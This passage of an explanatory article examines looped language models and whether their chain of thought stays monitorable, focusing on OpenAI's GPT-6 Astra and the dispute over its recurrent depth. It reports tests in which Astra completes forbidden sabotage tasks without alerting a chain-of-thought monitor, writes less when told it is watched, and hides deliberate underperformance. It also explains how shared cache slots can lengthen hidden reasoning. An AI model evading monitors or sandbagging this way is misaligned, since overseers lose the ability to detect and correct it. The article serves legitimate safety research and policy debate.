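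Researchers could test how much Ouro's next loop depends on the readable part of its state. Engels and colleagues kept only the most likely words in the vectors that DiffusionGemma passes between drafts, and its performance didn't change. If Ouro also performed as well when only its top few predictions passed from one loop to the next, its log would be much stronger evidence. Ouro may need some retraining first, because its loops have never received this kind of input.

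### Does looping weaken the written reasoning?

Extra loops could also change what a model writes. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*) ran the reasoning versions of Ouro with 4, 6 and 8 loops on eight tasks. Each prompt included a cue, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the written reasoning revealed that the model had relied on the cue.

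The score corrects for answers the model would have got right without the cue. Suppose the cue raises the rate of correct answers from 40 to 80 per cent. At least half of the correct answers then depend on the cue. A monitor that flags 30 per cent of all correct answers scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The score is capped at 1.

When instructed to conceal the cue, the smaller Ouro model was harder to monitor with 8 loops than with 4 on three tasks. The score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic, from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science, and from 54.4 to 43.6 per cent on engineering. The trends on the other five tasks were weaker or different.

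The model was trained with four loops, so its writing may have changed at eight because the conditions were unfamiliar. Its accuracy held up on most tasks, which counts against a general breakdown, but Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's predictions of ordinary text get worse after the fourth loop. A model trained with eight loops would be a better test. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is less controlled because the models also differ in their training.

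### How many loops are practical

The benefit of each extra loop shrinks. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) fits the accuracy of small looped models with the formula

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

where $D$ is the number of layers the model runs, counting repeats. Going from 16 to 32 loops would then add only as much accuracy as going from 8 to 16, at twice the extra cost. Huginn achieved 95 per cent of its improvement in predicting the prompt within 8 to 10 loops, according to Olszowiec and colleagues. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) reports that its keys and values also change less with each loop. But the useful number depends on the task. On hard science questions, Geiping and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

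Looping saves parameters but not necessarily computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with an ordinary one that has 2.7 times as many parameters and needs the same computation to run. The ordinary model performed as well or better and took less computation to train. But *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Loopie, a family of looped mixture-of-experts models, consistently outperforms ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation. If others can reproduce this, developers will have a stronger reason to build large looped models.

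Memory is another constraint. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the usual software stores separate keys and values for every loop. If each of Huginn's attention heads stores its own keys and values, 132 layers need 132 × 2 × 5,280 = 1,393,920 numbers per token, more than eight times as many as Pythia-2.8B. The obvious way to save memory is to let loops share cache slots, but this can remove the limit on hidden depth.

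### When loops share a cache

Geiping and colleagues tried giving the loop a fixed number of slots per token and overwriting the oldest entries. With 10 loops and 5 slots, the slots change as follows:

| Slot | First written by | Overwritten by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loop 1 | Loop 6 |
| 2 | Loop 2 | Loop 7 |
| 3 | Loop 3 | Loop 8 |
| 4 | Loop 4 | Loop 9 |
| 5 | Loop 5 | Loop 10 |

When the model starts on the next token, loop 1 reads slot 1. For the previous token, this slot now holds the entry from loop 6, which includes the results of five earlier loops. The new token's loops build on these results, and its own loop 6 overwrites its slot 1. The first loop at the third token then reads that entry, and so on. Each token adds five loops to the longest path, so after $n$ generated tokens it contains

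$$10 + 5(n-1)$$

loops. That is 15 for two tokens and 5,005 for 1,000, compared with 10 for any length of text if each loop has its own slot. The model still has to write tokens to extend the path, but they could be meaningless filler because the results travel through the cache.

A similar path can form when the model stops looping early on easy tokens. The skipped loops leave no entries for those tokens, so Geiping and colleagues let the model read the deepest entry available. If the software does this on every loop, the first loop at one token can read the entry from the last loop at the previous token.

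Huginn can have a path of this length without reasoning along it. Geiping and colleagues introduced the shared slots only after training, so training can't have rewarded the model for using the path. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the model scored 5.86 with four slots and 5.63 with the full cache, which shows only that sharing did no harm. A developer who trained a model while it generated text with shared slots could reward hidden reasoning across tokens.

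Sharing also complicates replay, as vector feedback does in the full-bandwidth transformer. If the software runs each loop on all the tokens of a finished text before starting the next loop, loop 1 never reads an entry from loop 6, and the long path disappears. The replay has to process the generated tokens one at a time, with the same number of slots and the same rule for overwriting them. Outsiders need these details, as well as the number of loops, to work out how deep a closed model's hidden computation can be.

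## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth

Outsiders lack most of these details for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) attributes the report to an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.) Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the NLS depth paper, wrote that the news, if true, might be the "single worst development" for AI safety so far.

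### What OpenAI has confirmed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He expected monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny the recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

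| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Astra uses looping | The Information's anonymous source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without a published calculation |
| It runs two to four loops | Outsiders' guesses |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI's own tests |
| Looping caused part of this decline | Some outsiders suspect it; OpenAI disagrees |

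GPT-4's number of layers is secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can turn Pachocki's ratio into a depth. The blog Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 layers for illustration, which would let Astra run up to 240 layers per token. A model with 120 layers could reach this limit by running 60 of them once and the other 60 three times, and a model with 60 layers could do so by running all of them four times. The ratio therefore limits the total number of layer runs per token but still allows several loops.

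If the ratio is correct, it rules out the designs that worry researchers most, such as models that feed their last vector back at every token. But Pachocki did not explain how OpenAI calculated it, and the result depends on what the company counts as readable and whether it included paths through cache slots that the loops share.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability before the release, published the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and summarised them in a shorter *Safety overview* (2026). Both documents mainly compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

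One set of tests comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. A monitor sees only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or everything, and has to judge, for example, whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor's score is roughly the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the positive cases and clears 90 per cent of the negative ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

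Nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything in these tests, but its chain of thought was still less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing at all. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the difference mostly disappeared in three of the test environments. It remained in two others, which concern destructive actions and the influence of a patient's opinion on medical answers. In those two, the experimenters' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change.

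A monitor given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint. But in one test the monitor did better on Astra only because Astra hid confidential figures less skilfully than Sol, and in two others the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A monitor given everything generally did worse on Astra.

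The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Astra before its release. AISI's and OpenAI's results show two abilities that could weaken monitoring. One is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The other is the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning.

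| Measurement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test, chains of thought of 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Controllability, AISI's test | 93% | 48% | – |
| Length of mathematics problems solved half the time without written reasoning, AISI's test | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | – |

(The last row measures problems by the time they take a person.)

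In one of OpenAI's examples, testers asked Astra about a historical nickname and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A monitor reading that chain of thought would have learned nothing about how the model found the answer. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who is alarmed that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". But AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure.

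### Results under adversarial conditions

In the adversarial tests, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was watching, instructed it to escape detection, or both. Three results stand out:

- **Sabotage.** Astra was substantially better than Sol at completing a forbidden side task without alerting a monitor that read only its chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's production monitor did less well, and sometimes failed to give a case the priority that alerts the security team.
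- **Awareness of monitoring.** The testers told Astra to attack a decoy system. Without any mention of monitoring, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the testers only mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught all of them.
- **Deliberate failure.** Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent when instructed to. When the instructions also told them to hide this, the monitor recognised nearly 100 per cent of Sol's deliberate mistakes from its chain of thought, but less than 11 per cent of Astra's.

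Deliberate failure is the hardest of these to detect from actions, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model meant to give it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This weakness partly predates Astra, since the first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes on the knowledge test, even though it had access to all their output.

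Another test produced a more reassuring result. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while working on a coding task, choosing problems that it can solve only with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. A monitor that saw everything always noticed the attempt. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, considers this too optimistic. A model could use its chain of thought for the harmless parts of a harmful plan and leave out only the incriminating part, so the risk extends to tasks that need some written reasoning. The mathematics test doesn't cover this case, because the whole side task was forbidden and any visible work on it counted as evidence.

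OpenAI says in its summary that its findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations". That is true of the findings on successful evasion, but not of those on lost information, which came from ordinary tests where Astra wrote shorter and less revealing chains of thought without being told to.

OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both internally and for customers, and its monitors read actions as well as reasoning. It doesn't plan to offer a mode without reasoning. It is also investigating why controllability rose, and studying monitors that read activations and training methods that encourage openness without teaching the model to disguise its reasoning. The company says it won't accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what that limit is.

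### Why the tests can't identify the cause

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater controllability, and fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish the content of the chain of thought to any significant degree. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three other reasons why monitoring is getting weaker:

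- Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary they have tried to keep around the chain of thought.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pre-training lets models do more without writing anything down.

Looping could also have contributed to the ability named in the last of these reasons. Pachocki's list shows that monitorability could decline without looping, but it doesn't rule out that looping contributed in Astra.

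The published results can't settle the dispute because Astra and Sol differ in much more than their architecture. OpenAI also changed the pre-training data and the way it grades the model during reinforcement learning, and Astra is more capable in general. The tests measure the combined effect of these differences.

OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. If the number of loops stayed the same throughout, looping alone can't have caused the rise. But it could have made the rise larger, since a model that needs less text to solve a problem can more easily follow instructions about what that text should contain. OpenAI's data are consistent with this, because controllability rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning.

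Pachocki's depth ratio doesn't exclude a contribution either. If Sol and Astra are both within a factor of two of GPT-4, Sol could have as little as half of GPT-4's depth and Astra as much as twice, a fourfold difference. One rough estimate from open-weight models is that the length of problem a model can solve without written reasoning doubles when its layers increase by a factor of 1.3. The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings. At that rate, Astra would need

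$$1.3^{3.1} \approx 2.3$$

times as many layers per token as Sol. This is no evidence that depth caused the rise, because deeper models also tend to be better in other ways, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. But it shows that even a modest increase in depth could matter.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that general progress can't account for the whole decline. Past trends suggested that Astra would manage mathematics problems of about 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning. The paper also cites a March 2026 OpenAI paper which found that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, whereas Astra's controllability increased. Besides looping, the possible causes it lists include pre-training text that describes how laboratories monitor the chain of thought. However, the trend is an informal extrapolation, and Astra's prior exposure to the test problems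 could explain part of the amount by which it exceeded the trend.

A controlled comparison would need models that differ only in their layers and loops. One version might look like this:

| Model | Different layers | Passes | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Looped | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| Deep | 64 | 1 | 64 |

The looped, shallow and deep models would all get the same data and the same reinforcement learning. Comparing the looped model with the shallow one would show how the extra pass affects monitorability, and comparing it with the deep one would show whether repeating a layer is worse for monitorability than adding a new one. The deep model would have about twice as many parameters, so a narrower version would also be useful.

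The experimenters should report results both with and without matching chain-of-thought length. Looping might reduce monitorability by shortening the chain of thought, and comparing only chains of equal length would hide this effect. Running the finished Astra with fewer loops would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret because a model can behave differently with a number of loops it wasn't trained on.

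### Is a loop worse than a layer?

According to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra itself was significantly harder to monitor, but he worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy its ability to monitor the model. Making an ordinary model ten times deeper requires training ten times as many layers, whereas a looped model might need only more loops and some additional training. Greenblatt raised the possibility that OpenAI had already trained Astra to use many loops but was running it with few.

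A common reply is that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model, because both run 64 layers before they emit a token. Astral Codex Ten adds that OpenAI doubled the number of layers from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and few people saw this as a threat to oversight. If anything, repeating the same weights restricts what a looped model can compute, so its hidden reasoning might be weaker than that of an ordinary model of equal depth.

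The reply answers the claim that looping in itself makes a model opaque, but not Shlegeris's worry that developers will stop keeping depth equal once they can increase it cheaply. Whether they will depends partly on running costs. Each pass takes computing power that could have gone to writing more tokens, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that OpenAI chose a small number of loops because this gave the best balance between the two. A better method of training models with many loops could shift that balance towards more hidden computation.

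Others objected to the precedent. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several experts told Kahn that other companies would probably copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Pachocki also fears a race, and TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Competitors who wrongly believe that OpenAI has given up on readable reasoning might give it up themselves. Both fears are reasonable, and a published depth figure that outsiders could check would help address both.

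### Is the chain of thought too fragile to rely on?

Some critics think the argument about loops distracts from the bigger mistake of relying on the chain of thought at all. If ordinary progress in training makes the chain of thought less informative, avoiding looped architectures only delays the problem. In the meantime, readable reasoning may give developers too much confidence. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked, and writes in the same essay that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

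OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and had a monitor look for serious misbehaviour using the chain of thought. The monitor flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI takes the lower count as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which may be right, but the monitor could also have flagged fewer cases because Astra's chain of thought leaves out more than Sol's. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could have people or a second monitor judge a sample of the tasks from the actions alone.

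Other evidence for Astra's alignment doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from the models' actions. When Sol faced very hard security problems without its usual safeguards, it made a substantial attack on a decoy outside its assigned target in 55.4 per cent of runs, whereas Astra never did. These results are still limited, because Astra often recognises that it is being tested.

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring can agree that it is fragile and still want to preserve it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that reading models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Korbak and colleagues had also described the method as useful but fragile in 2025. The critics' argument is a good reason to develop other methods, but giving up the chain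 of thought before those methods work would leave auditors with less evidence.

Pachocki also proposes combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. He says that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, but doesn't say what result would make it do so.

### What developers could disclose

A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out, in three parts, what AI companies should make public.

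**Externally verified depth.** Companies would regularly report the approximate opaque serial depth of all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes they never release. Outside evaluators would check the figures, but might not need to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims to the evaluator could be enough. Companies would also publish their method for estimating depth and apply it to open-weight models.

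Pachocki's statement meets only part of this request. It covers OpenAI's current frontier models, but he gave no method, named no outside verifier and chose a reference model whose depth is secret. A ratio to an open model, as Sheffield and colleagues recommend, would reveal little more about Astra's design, but outsiders could use it to calculate a figure for depth.

Redwood offers a second measure, which compares a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. Suppose that in past models, a 5-point gain in overall ability came with a 4-point gain in ability without written reasoning. If a new architecture adds 5 points to overall ability and 12 points to ability without written reasoning, it has increased hidden reasoning disproportionately. This measure would capture changes in training as well as in architecture, so it might have shown Astra to be unusual even if its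 depth had barely changed.

Companies would publish the results of their monitorability tests and explain how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public, for example every six months. The tests would use both prompts and additional training to try to make a model hide its reasoning, because a model might otherwise conceal what it can do. The experts would also study real cases of misbehaviour and check whether the model had written down its decision.

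OpenAI has disclosed more about Astra's monitorability than about its depth. Its system card reports unfavourable results in detail and includes AISI's findings. But AISI had limited time, didn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. The dispute over looping still lacks a comparison between architectures.

In a published policy, companies would explain which architectures they think could allow much more latent reasoning, what evidence would show that such an architecture is still monitorable, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They would also disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into these architectures. OpenAI's promise not to accept losses of monitorability beyond a limit would be more useful if the company stated the limit and how it will test whether a model has crossed it.

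Redwood Research acknowledges that these disclosures would reveal some trade secrets, but argues that the public interest outweighs this concern. The proposal also covers vectors that agents share with one another. Depth doesn't fully measure this kind of communication, because two agents that exchange parts of their caches could communicate in a form nobody can read while adding little depth. Companies would therefore need to describe such channels separately.

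Some of these ideas already had support inside the laboratories. The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Pachocki. According to TNW, it recommended that developers publish monitorability results in their system cards and consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI has since promised to include such results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as the chain of thought remains an important part of its safety strategy. It has also released test data and code that other companies can use.

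OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model enters the market. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations, safeguards and external evaluators' findings, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check how a company scored a test, but can't tell from them how many times the model looped before it produced each token.
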